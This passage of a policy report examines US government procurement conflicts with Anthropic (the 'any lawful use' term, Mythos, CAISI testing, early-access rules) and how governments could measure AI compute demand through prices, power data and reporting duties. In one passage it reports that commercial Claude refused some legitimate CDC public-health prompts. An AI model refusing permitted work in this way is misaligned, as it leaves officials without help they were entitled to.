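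By either account, ending the use of one supplier took most of the 220 days between Hegseth's order and the announcement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's CSET, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play". A government that wanted to stop using a dangerous model would face the same difficulty and might have less time.

The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using it, he said, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). That does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic prohibits battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader description than the two limits in the court record.

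There is little sign that the military used less AI as a result. Vincent reports that it now uses several suppliers instead of one, and that Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He offered no measurements, and as the official responsible for the change, he had an incentive to favor it.

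One official who uses GenAI.mil said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home. The official mostly blamed the government platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox. If that experience is typical, the department's computer systems may be slowing its use of AI more than the loss of Claude is.

### Mythos and the limits of a boycott

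While the government was excluding Claude, it was seeking access to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and presented it as a tool for defensive cybersecurity because it is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying the model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

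The NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a risk. MyJoyOnline quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Michael explained the apparent contradiction in May by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

Lin treated the interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. They may instead have thought the risk worth taking for a capability they could not get elsewhere. Either way, the boycott was weakest where the product was hardest to replace. A government that used purchasing to restrain advanced AI would face the same problem, because the models it most wanted to restrain might be the ones its own agencies most wanted to use.

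### Effects on other customers

The ban also affected some of Anthropic's other business before the March injunction. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Anthropic's technology.

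In most of these cases companies were considering a change of supplier, so AI use may have moved to other suppliers without slowing down. Anthropic, which was asking a court for protection, forecast that a full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the case, but Lin attributed this to the injunction, which had kept most of the ban from taking effect.

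By that forecast, Hegseth's ban on contractors would have cost Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. If "several billion" means at least $2 billion, the wider ban would have cost at least 20 times as much. The court rejected the part of the ban that covered contractors' unrelated business. Under the surviving designation, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but companies may still use Claude elsewhere. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors and subcontractors that rely on Claude for government work still face legal risk.

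### Terms for the other suppliers

The "any lawful use" term applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. The department has signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI since the dispute began, according to MyJoyOnline. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but they may still have negotiated safeguards in private. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei used the term "safety theater" for a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on. He was criticising a competitor, and outsiders cannot judge whether he was right without seeing the contract.

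The term allows the military to use a model for any lawful purpose, and the main change so far is in who decides which uses are allowed. Nobody has published evidence that officials have since used a model for something Anthropic would have prohibited.

The Energy Department's "unbiased AI" clause requires suppliers to comply with the government's principles on ideological bias, so it restricts the product rather than the customer. A supplier that breaks these principles can lose its contract. The clause also applies to all subcontractors, so it could lead even developers without government contracts of their own to change how a model answers questions. But no one has published a comparison of any model before and after the clause, and a requirement about political bias would not by itself delay a dangerous model.

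The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 puts further pressure on suppliers by directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman notes that it also covers subcontractors. The government could use the memorandum to exclude a developer like Anthropic without calling the company a supply chain risk, which would avoid the legal definition that the two courts read differently. The limit "where the law allows" could still block such an exclusion, because Lin's reasoning about retaliation concerned the government's motive as well as the statute it chose.

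### Testing and early access

Testing before release is the federal policy with the clearest potential to delay the release of a dangerous model, but it did not begin as a condition of government purchases. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements that let CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

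The agreements are increasingly tied to purchasing. In March CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, so CAISI's results can now influence which models agencies adopt. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described the administration as using federal contracts to exert influence while it expanded the voluntary tests.

Nobody outside the process can tell whether a test has ever delayed a model's release. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented its new executive order. Testing continued, but without published assessments the public cannot tell whether a developer fixed a fault, postponed a release or ignored the result.

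That executive order, signed nearly four weeks after the May agreements, created a second route. Developers may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning its cyber capabilities need special handling. The NSA director decides. The developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft after its former AI adviser, David Sacks, and other technology leaders reportedly objected. The industry feared, among other things, that voluntary review would turn into a licence. The president signed a version with a shorter period 12 days after the cancellation. Within days, OpenAI said it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right".

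Even a developer that cooperated fully would face little delay. Waiting for the whole access period would take 30 days, but the developer might lose no time if it ran its own tests during that period. The order could also speed up deployment, because it directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The "covered" label, which is meant to mark a model as risky, could therefore help the developer find customers for it.

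### Whether any condition delayed or changed a model

None of these cases includes a documented delay to a frontier model's public release because of a purchase condition.

| Case | What the government wanted | Response | Known effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | No supplier limits on lawful military use | Anthropic refused; the Pentagon signed contracts with others | Different suppliers inside the Pentagon; some customers switched |
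| "Unbiased AI" clause | Compliance with principles on bias | Contractors must accept it and pass it on | None measured |
| NSPM-11 | Conduct consistent with the administration's AI policies | No public test yet | None documented |
| CAISI agreements | Access to models before and after release | Five developers joined | Unknown, because the results are mostly private |
| 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days of early access | OpenAI said it would comply | No documented delay |

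Government demand changed what some agencies received. The commercial version of Claude has a safeguard that can sometimes intervene when it detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and Claude Gov lacks it. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for public health work. These changes reduced the restrictions on officials, and there is no sign that they spread to ordinary customers.

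The small number of cases limits how far the findings generalise. If the five conditions in the table were a random sample and none had delayed a model, the true share of such conditions that cause a delay could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). But the sample is not random, because all five come from one country under one administration that mostly wanted faster adoption. A government that wanted restraint might use the same powers with different results.

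Conflicts are also easier to find than agreements. Anthropic's refusal led to a 59-page ruling and hundreds of pages of evidence, while a developer that delayed a model to satisfy a customer might leave no public record. The Anthropic case is therefore good evidence of how a government can punish a supplier and how long it needs to replace one, but poor evidence of how often suppliers give in.

The longest delay recorded in these cases came from ordinary security vetting. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that let it support classified projects. The wait was about 18 times as long as the early access period in the executive order, and it delayed only the government's own use.

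## Measurements of compute demand and what governments could do with them live

A government could target its contracts and inspections better if it knew how much compute developers were currently using. Much of this information already exists. Index companies publish daily chip rental prices, and utilities continuously meter large data centres. But the public figures measure different things, and the records that would reveal most about a single site are private.

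### Demand, capacity, orders and use

Demand for compute is the amount buyers want at the current price. Nobody can observe it directly, so analysts look at installed capacity (chips in place and ready to run), orders (chips, rental time or electricity that a firm has asked for but not yet received) and use (the hours chips spend working).

Orders can be many times larger than capacity. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists large groups of Nvidia GPUs as of 1 October 2026, distinguishes between chips that are deployed, being installed and only announced. At the site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, it lists at least 131,000 GPUs being installed and a target of 450,000. The Saudi company Humain plans a first phase of 18,000 GPUs and up to 600,000 in total. Some plans also disappear. The index dropped a reported order of 36,000 GPUs for Aolani Cloud in Malaysia after it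 proved inconsistent with the company's own figures.

Chips can stand idle while demand is high. According to BCG, a consultancy, only 1% of data-centre space is vacant, and customers have already committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. Yet some companies use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they rent or own, a figure BCG takes from the software firm Cast.AI. They keep the idle chips because they might not be able to get more later. An official would think such a company was desperate for compute or had far too much, depending on whether they saw only its orders or only its utilisation records.

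Some demand for compute appears in neither orders nor use. Until recently, when compute ran short, AI companies slowed their service or limited each subscriber's use but kept prices the same. More of them now charge by the amount used, and Anthropic began moving business customers to usage-based pricing in April 2026.

### Rental prices and futures

The fastest public data series on compute demand is the hourly rental price of a chip. 杨 reports in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that the data company Silicon Data publishes daily rental prices for the H100, the B200 and other AI chips, using data from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals.

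These prices are a poor measure of demand because supply affects them just as much. BCG puts the rate for an H100 at around $8 an hour at its peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. The price fell by about three-quarters during the two years in which, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold, so a government that relied on the price would have wrongly concluded that demand was collapsing. The price probably fell because supply grew even faster than demand and newer chips made the H100 less attractive.

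Purchase prices have a different weakness. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, but argues that Nvidia is so dominant that it largely sets such prices.

Rental indices also miss many deals because large customers negotiate privately, and each index adjusts for differences between chips and contracts in its own way. BCG found that, as a result, two indices can give significantly different prices for the same GPU on the same day. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) examines the effect of missing quotes using daily records from Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace. Its reference price is the median of at least three quotes, one for each category of machine. The test data contain 9,928 valid quotes for five GPU models over 381 days, or about five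 quotes per model per day. Researchers can remove some of these quotes and measure how far the median moves, but no source the paper cites shows the prices of the unrecorded offers.

Futures prices could show how scarce traders expect compute to be in the months ahead. If traders expected a shortage next spring, contracts for those months would become more expensive now. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced contracts that each represent a month's rent of an H100 or a B200, and planned to launch them on 5 October. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, did not approve them in time, as The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported. The CFTC has since extended its review by at least 60 days, and trading cannot start before early 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which relays the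 Financial Times.

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises concerns that most compute prices come from private deals between two parties, that prices vary widely between providers and regions, and that dominant companies may have enough power to manipulate them. The size of the market is also uncertain. The CFTC cites Federico Bandi's estimate that the compute installed at the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. According to Baker Botts, the CFTC also asks whether a contract should settle at a price that the regulator cannot independently observe. Officials who used a rental index to judge demand would also be relying on prices they could not independently observe.

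### Sales, cloud regions and satellite images

Nvidia's sales figures cover most of the world's AI compute and are published about a month after each quarter ends, but they are in dollars rather than numbers of chips. They also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Customs records usually appear a month or more after the goods cross the border, and their accuracy depends on honest and consistent labels. Malaysia and China, for example, recorded very different values for the same trade in servers.

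The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, counts the places where customers can rent AI chips. Its software checks the public systems of seven cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, to see which GPUs they offer in each "availability zone", a location that may contain several data centres. Each zone gets a tier based on its most capable chip. A zone with a single A100 gets the same tier as one with 100,000 B200s. The count can therefore show which countries have any rentable chips suitable for training, but not how many chips they have or how heavily the chips are used. It leaves out private data centres, and its periodic snapshots can miss recent changes.

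Satellite images are better at showing the size of individual sites. Epoch AI combines them with building permits and company statements. It estimates a site's power capacity from the visible cooling equipment, then estimates the number of chips from that capacity. Images do not show what the chips are doing, but infrared sensors can detect the heat from a working data centre. Ansari describes this as a way to find undeclared data centres.

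Delays of a few months matter at the fastest-growing sites. SpaceX's June prospectus listed 220,000 GPUs online at Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to its AI business. On 25 September, Elon Musk put the number at 550,000. The State of AI Report uses his figure but notes that it comes from a social media post, not a filing.

### Electricity and connection requests

A utility can read a large customer's meter every few minutes, but public totals take much longer to appear. The International Energy Agency, for example, publishes its estimates of world data-centre electricity use months after the year they cover.

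Requests to connect to the grid come earlier, often years before a site opens, but many of the projects are never built. In late 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was tracking more than 200 gigawatts of requests from large customers, most of them data centres. That was more than twice the highest demand it had ever recorded from all customers, about 85.5 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for one project, or apply before they have found customers or funding. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires large customers to pay for grid studies and disclose duplicate requests within the state.

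Malaysia has the same problem. w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026) reports that data centres there must now declare their demand year by year and reach 85% of their declared maximum. Operators will also have to pay for capacity they reserve but do not use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). By November 2026, only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating, so a count of approvals would have been more than twice the number of working sites.

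Operators' logs, such as cloud billing records and readings from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, are the only records that measure chip use directly. They record it with almost no delay, but each log covers only one company's chips, and an operator that wanted to hide its use could falsify its logs.

| Series | Source | Typical delay | Coverage | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Marketplaces and index companies | About a day | Rented chips, with few private deals | Supply moves the price too |
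| Futures | Exchanges | None, once trading starts | Expected H100 and B200 rents | Manipulation of the underlying index |
| Chip sales | Company accounts | One to four months | Good for Nvidia, poor for Google and Amazon | Converting dollars to chips |
| Trade records | Customs offices | A month or more | Declared shipments across borders | False or inconsistent labels |
| Cloud regions | OECD | Varies between snapshots | Public clouds of seven companies | Counts locations, not chips |
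| Satellite images | Epoch AI | Weeks to months | Mostly the largest sites | Estimating chips from cooling equipment |
| Electricity use | Utilities and energy agencies | Minutes for a meter, months for world totals | Any metered site | Includes work unrelated to AI |
| Connection requests | Grid operators | Weeks to months | Planned sites | Duplicate and speculative projects |
| Utilisation logs | Data-centre operators | Seconds to minutes | One operator's chips | Falsified or missing records |

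Rental prices are currently the only series in the table that is both public and close to real time. Meter readings and utilisation logs are faster, but a government would need legal powers or the companies' consent to see them.

### Whether a hidden cluster would show up

Suppose a government compares the number of chips sold with the number that owners declare, and the comparison has an error of 5%. With 10 million chips, the error is 500,000 chips, five times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster. The government could not tell whether such a cluster was missing. To detect a gap that size, it would have to reduce the error to well below 1%.

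Counting each site separately can help. If the 10 million chips are in 100 sites of 100,000, and each count has a standard error of 5,000 chips, some sites will come out too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is:

√100 × 5,000 = 50,000 chips

But if inspectors make the same mistake everywhere, such as assuming the wrong power use per chip, the errors add up to 500,000 again.

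The cluster would also be hard to find in world electricity figures. According to the State of AI Report, Anthropic's lease at the older Colossus 1 site covers more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Counting only the site's 200,000 H100s and H200s raises that to 1.5 kilowatts, at which rate 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and that their consumption had been growing by about 12% a year. One more year at that rate gives 465 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 53,000 megawatts. The cluster's share would be:

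150 / 53,000 ≈ 0.28%

One year of normal growth adds about 38 times as much power demand as this cluster. But the cluster's 150 megawatts would be obvious on the site's own meter, and the utility would have to plan for it in advance.

The meter reading would still not give an exact number of chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, an inspector would estimate 100,000 chips from 150 megawatts, while the ratio from the Anthropic lease would give about 110,000. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* rightly raises this objection to the Malaysian plan and adds that there may be no physical audits to settle the count. But if a site declared 100,000 working GPUs and drew only 30 megawatts, the discrepancy would be far too large to result from the choice of ratio.

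### Choosing where to inspect

To find such discrepancies, a government would need a list of the chips delivered to each site, the site's meter readings and, if possible, its utilisation logs. If officials found a large mismatch, they would ask the operator to explain it, and would visit the site if the explanation was unconvincing.

Even a rough test could save inspectors many visits. Suppose that 5 of 500 sites have sent chips elsewhere, and that the test flags 80% of these sites and 10% of honest ones. Inspectors would visit about 54 flagged sites and find four of the five, or one for every 13 visits. If they chose sites at random, they would find one for every 100 visits on average.

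Most of the flagged sites would therefore be innocent. Some would have chips still in boxes, broken equipment or few customers. A site may also open late. The State of AI Report lists a site in Norway where the cloud company Nscale was due to start service with 2,304 GPUs in August 2025, but it found no confirmation that this happened.

Fast data would matter most for chips that move soon after they arrive. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A monthly comparison of deliveries and meter readings might reveal this soon enough to trace the chips, whereas an annual report could arrive after the renter had closed down.

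### Updating thresholds

Regulators who set a threshold in FLOP need to know how large training runs are becoming. Ansari cites a finding that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If growth continued at the same rate, within two years the new threshold would cover as many frontier models as the old one does now. The AI Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for changing it automatically.

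Demand data alone could lead regulators to move the compute threshold in the wrong direction. Larger training runs are a reason to raise a threshold meant to cover only the biggest models, but better training methods are a reason to lower one meant to catch a dangerous capability, because models can then reach that capability with less compute. Regulators would need tests of the models to decide which reason was stronger.

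Total compute can also grow because more people are using finished models. If regulators mistook this growth for larger training runs, they would raise the threshold for no reason. They could avoid this mistake by collecting separate figures for training and inference. Quarterly figures would be frequent enough, since a review would probably take place once or twice a year.

### Warning of a sudden rise in training

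A warning is useful only if it arrives before the training run ends. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Weekly reports might miss the smaller run but would give three or four chances to notice the larger one, while quarterly sales figures would arrive too late for both.

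Officials would need utilisation data for each site and some evidence that the chips were being used for training. A workload classifier could provide such evidence, for example, though a disguised training run might evade it. After an alarm, officials might ask the operator to declare the workload and send inspectors if the operator refused.

Officials who rely only on GPU price and utilisation figures could easily mistake cryptocurrency mining for a surge in AI work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) describes what happened on the GPU marketplace Vast.ai when people began renting GPUs to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The share of low-cost GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%. Their median price rose by about 38%, while the price of data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which miners used less, rose by about 15%. The study attributes the difference of 23 percentage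 points to mining, assuming that prices for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

A popular new product could also cause a false alarm by increasing inference at many sites at once. Small training runs would go undetected. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is a thousandth of what the 100,000-chip cluster draws, so at a site of that size it could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

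### Checking an agreed slowdown

Suppose several developers agree to halve the compute they use for training. A developer that divides its chips equally between training and inference could switch off half of its training chips, cutting its total use by 25%. If it moved those chips to inference instead, its metered use might not change, even though it had kept the agreement. Utilisation and power data are therefore better suited to checking an agreement to switch chips off or stop adding capacity than an agreement to train less, which would also require workload checks.

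Governments would also need a baseline from before the agreement. A developer that expected a limit based on its past consumption could run idle chips at full power for a few weeks to get a higher allowance. Using a full year of earlier records, ideally from the utility, would make this more expensive.

An unexplained rise in power use above the agreed level would trigger a request for records and then an inspection. Eventually, the other parties might resume training themselves. Because that would end the agreement, the parties should first rule out innocent causes, such as a heatwave that makes the cooling system work harder. Compute can also grow while power use stays steady, because a developer that replaces old chips with more efficient ones gets more compute from the same 150 megawatts. The parties would therefore have to track chip deliveries as well as power. They would also need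 records from cloud companies, since a developer could meet its limit at its own facilities and rent chips elsewhere.

### Reporting duties in force and proposed

Existing duties each provide part of this information, and none of those compared below requires live data on training at each site.

| Duty | What someone must report | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing it will be met | In force |
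| EU energy-efficiency rules | Energy use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yearly | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Very large training runs and computing clusters | Under rules from the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Information from US-headquartered companies that want an exemption from licences in five countries | As a condition of the exemption | In force |
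| Malaysia's planned law | GPU imports and electricity use of data centres | Not announced | Bill expected in 2027 |

The revoked US order came closest to a register of sites capable of frontier training. Ansari says it covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, but says nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if an operator wanted to cheat. The EU and UK also depend on developers' own figures.

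Malaysia's plan would combine chip and power data, which a test for diverted chips needs. Johari said on 12 November that the requirement would become law, but Reuters's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described the law as still under consideration. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies must have their US licences by mid-February, so the Malaysian law may come too late to help with the first applications.

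The disclosure will cover only GPUs under US export controls, Johari said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That is enough to enforce American rules but not to estimate all the AI compute in Malaysia, because a data centre could use Chinese chips without declaring them. Its electricity meter would then show more power than its declared GPUs could use. Johari has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could replace a diverted chip with another and still report the right total.

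Malaysia has controlled exports of advanced US-origin AI chips since July 2025, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists the licensing system as in force. But according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, exporters must give 30 days' notice only if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may be used for weapons of mass destruction. On that reading, an ordinary reseller would not have to give notice, and the records would miss many of the shipments most relevant to AI.

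Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, reports that Malaysia's Energy Commission is creating a database of buildings' annual energy use per square metre that will include data centres. A sudden rise in a data centre's figure could suggest that its operator had filled an ordinary hall with AI chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

That question would remain even if Malaysia collected everything it plans to. ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute, argues that the country cannot enforce its moratorium on non-AI data centres because neither operators nor the government knows what a data centre is doing. It recommends rules for disclosing and verifying workloads. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that operators who rent out space and power may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. A disclosure rule for building owners would therefore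 also have to cover the tenants who own the chips and, in some cases, those tenants' customers.

### Keeping demand data confidential

Tan says most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Their utilisation logs could reveal when a developer starts a large training run or prepares to launch a product. A detailed list of sites and their power supplies would help an attacker choose a target. Officials might also use customer records to watch political opponents or favour domestic companies.

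If compute futures begin trading, advance knowledge of the data will also be worth money. An operator could keep chips off the rental market to raise an index on which it held contracts, and an official who saw a fall in utilisation before publication could bet on lower rental prices. A false report might then move a price as well as hide a training run.

Delaying publication would reduce these risks. Last month's utilisation figures are of little use to a trader, and preparations for a product launch are no longer secret once the launch has happened. But delaying the data for officials too would defeat the purpose of a warning system, so they would need the raw data quickly while everyone else received it later.

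Combining several companies' figures also has limits. If two companies own nearly all the chips in a region, each can subtract its own number from the published total and learn the other's. Publishing a figure for a larger area prevents this but makes the figure less useful to outside researchers.

Futures regulation already combines fast private reporting with slower public totals. Under the CFTC's large-trader system, clearing firms and brokers report the positions of large traders to the regulator every day. US law generally forbids the CFTC from publishing an individual trader's position. Each Friday it publishes totals of that Tuesday's positions by type of trader, but only for markets where at least 20 traders hold positions above the reporting level.

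A compute version could require each large site to report its chips, power and utilisation daily to a trusted data holder, perhaps a statistics office. The holder would run tests specified by law, send inspectors only the details of flagged sites, and publish regional totals a month later. Tan recommends something similar for Malaysia, a secure channel through which authorities could identify affected facilities without exposing commercial information. Rival states using this under a treaty would have to appoint the holder jointly and agree on who could change the tests.

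The 20-trader rule would be difficult to copy. Because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, few countries have 20 owners of large clusters. Compute reports would also be harder to check than futures positions. Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, so the two sides of the market must balance. For a chip in its owner's building, the closest equivalents to a second side are the manufacturer's sales records and the utility's meter readings, so the data holder would have to collect reports from manufacturers and utilities too.

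BCG suggests copying the oil market, where private price reporting agencies collect details of actual deals and publish a standard price. Such an agency could improve rental indices without a new law. But companies that report voluntarily can leave out deals they want to hide, and an agency paid by traders has little reason to collect data on chips that nobody rents out.

Fast reporting also needs a procedure for late or missing data. In early 2023 a cyberattack on the software company ION prevented some brokers from filing accurate reports on time, and the CFTC postponed its weekly publication for several weeks. In a compute agreement, other parties might see a similar gap as cheating, so the agreement would have to state how long data could be missing before inspectors visited the site.
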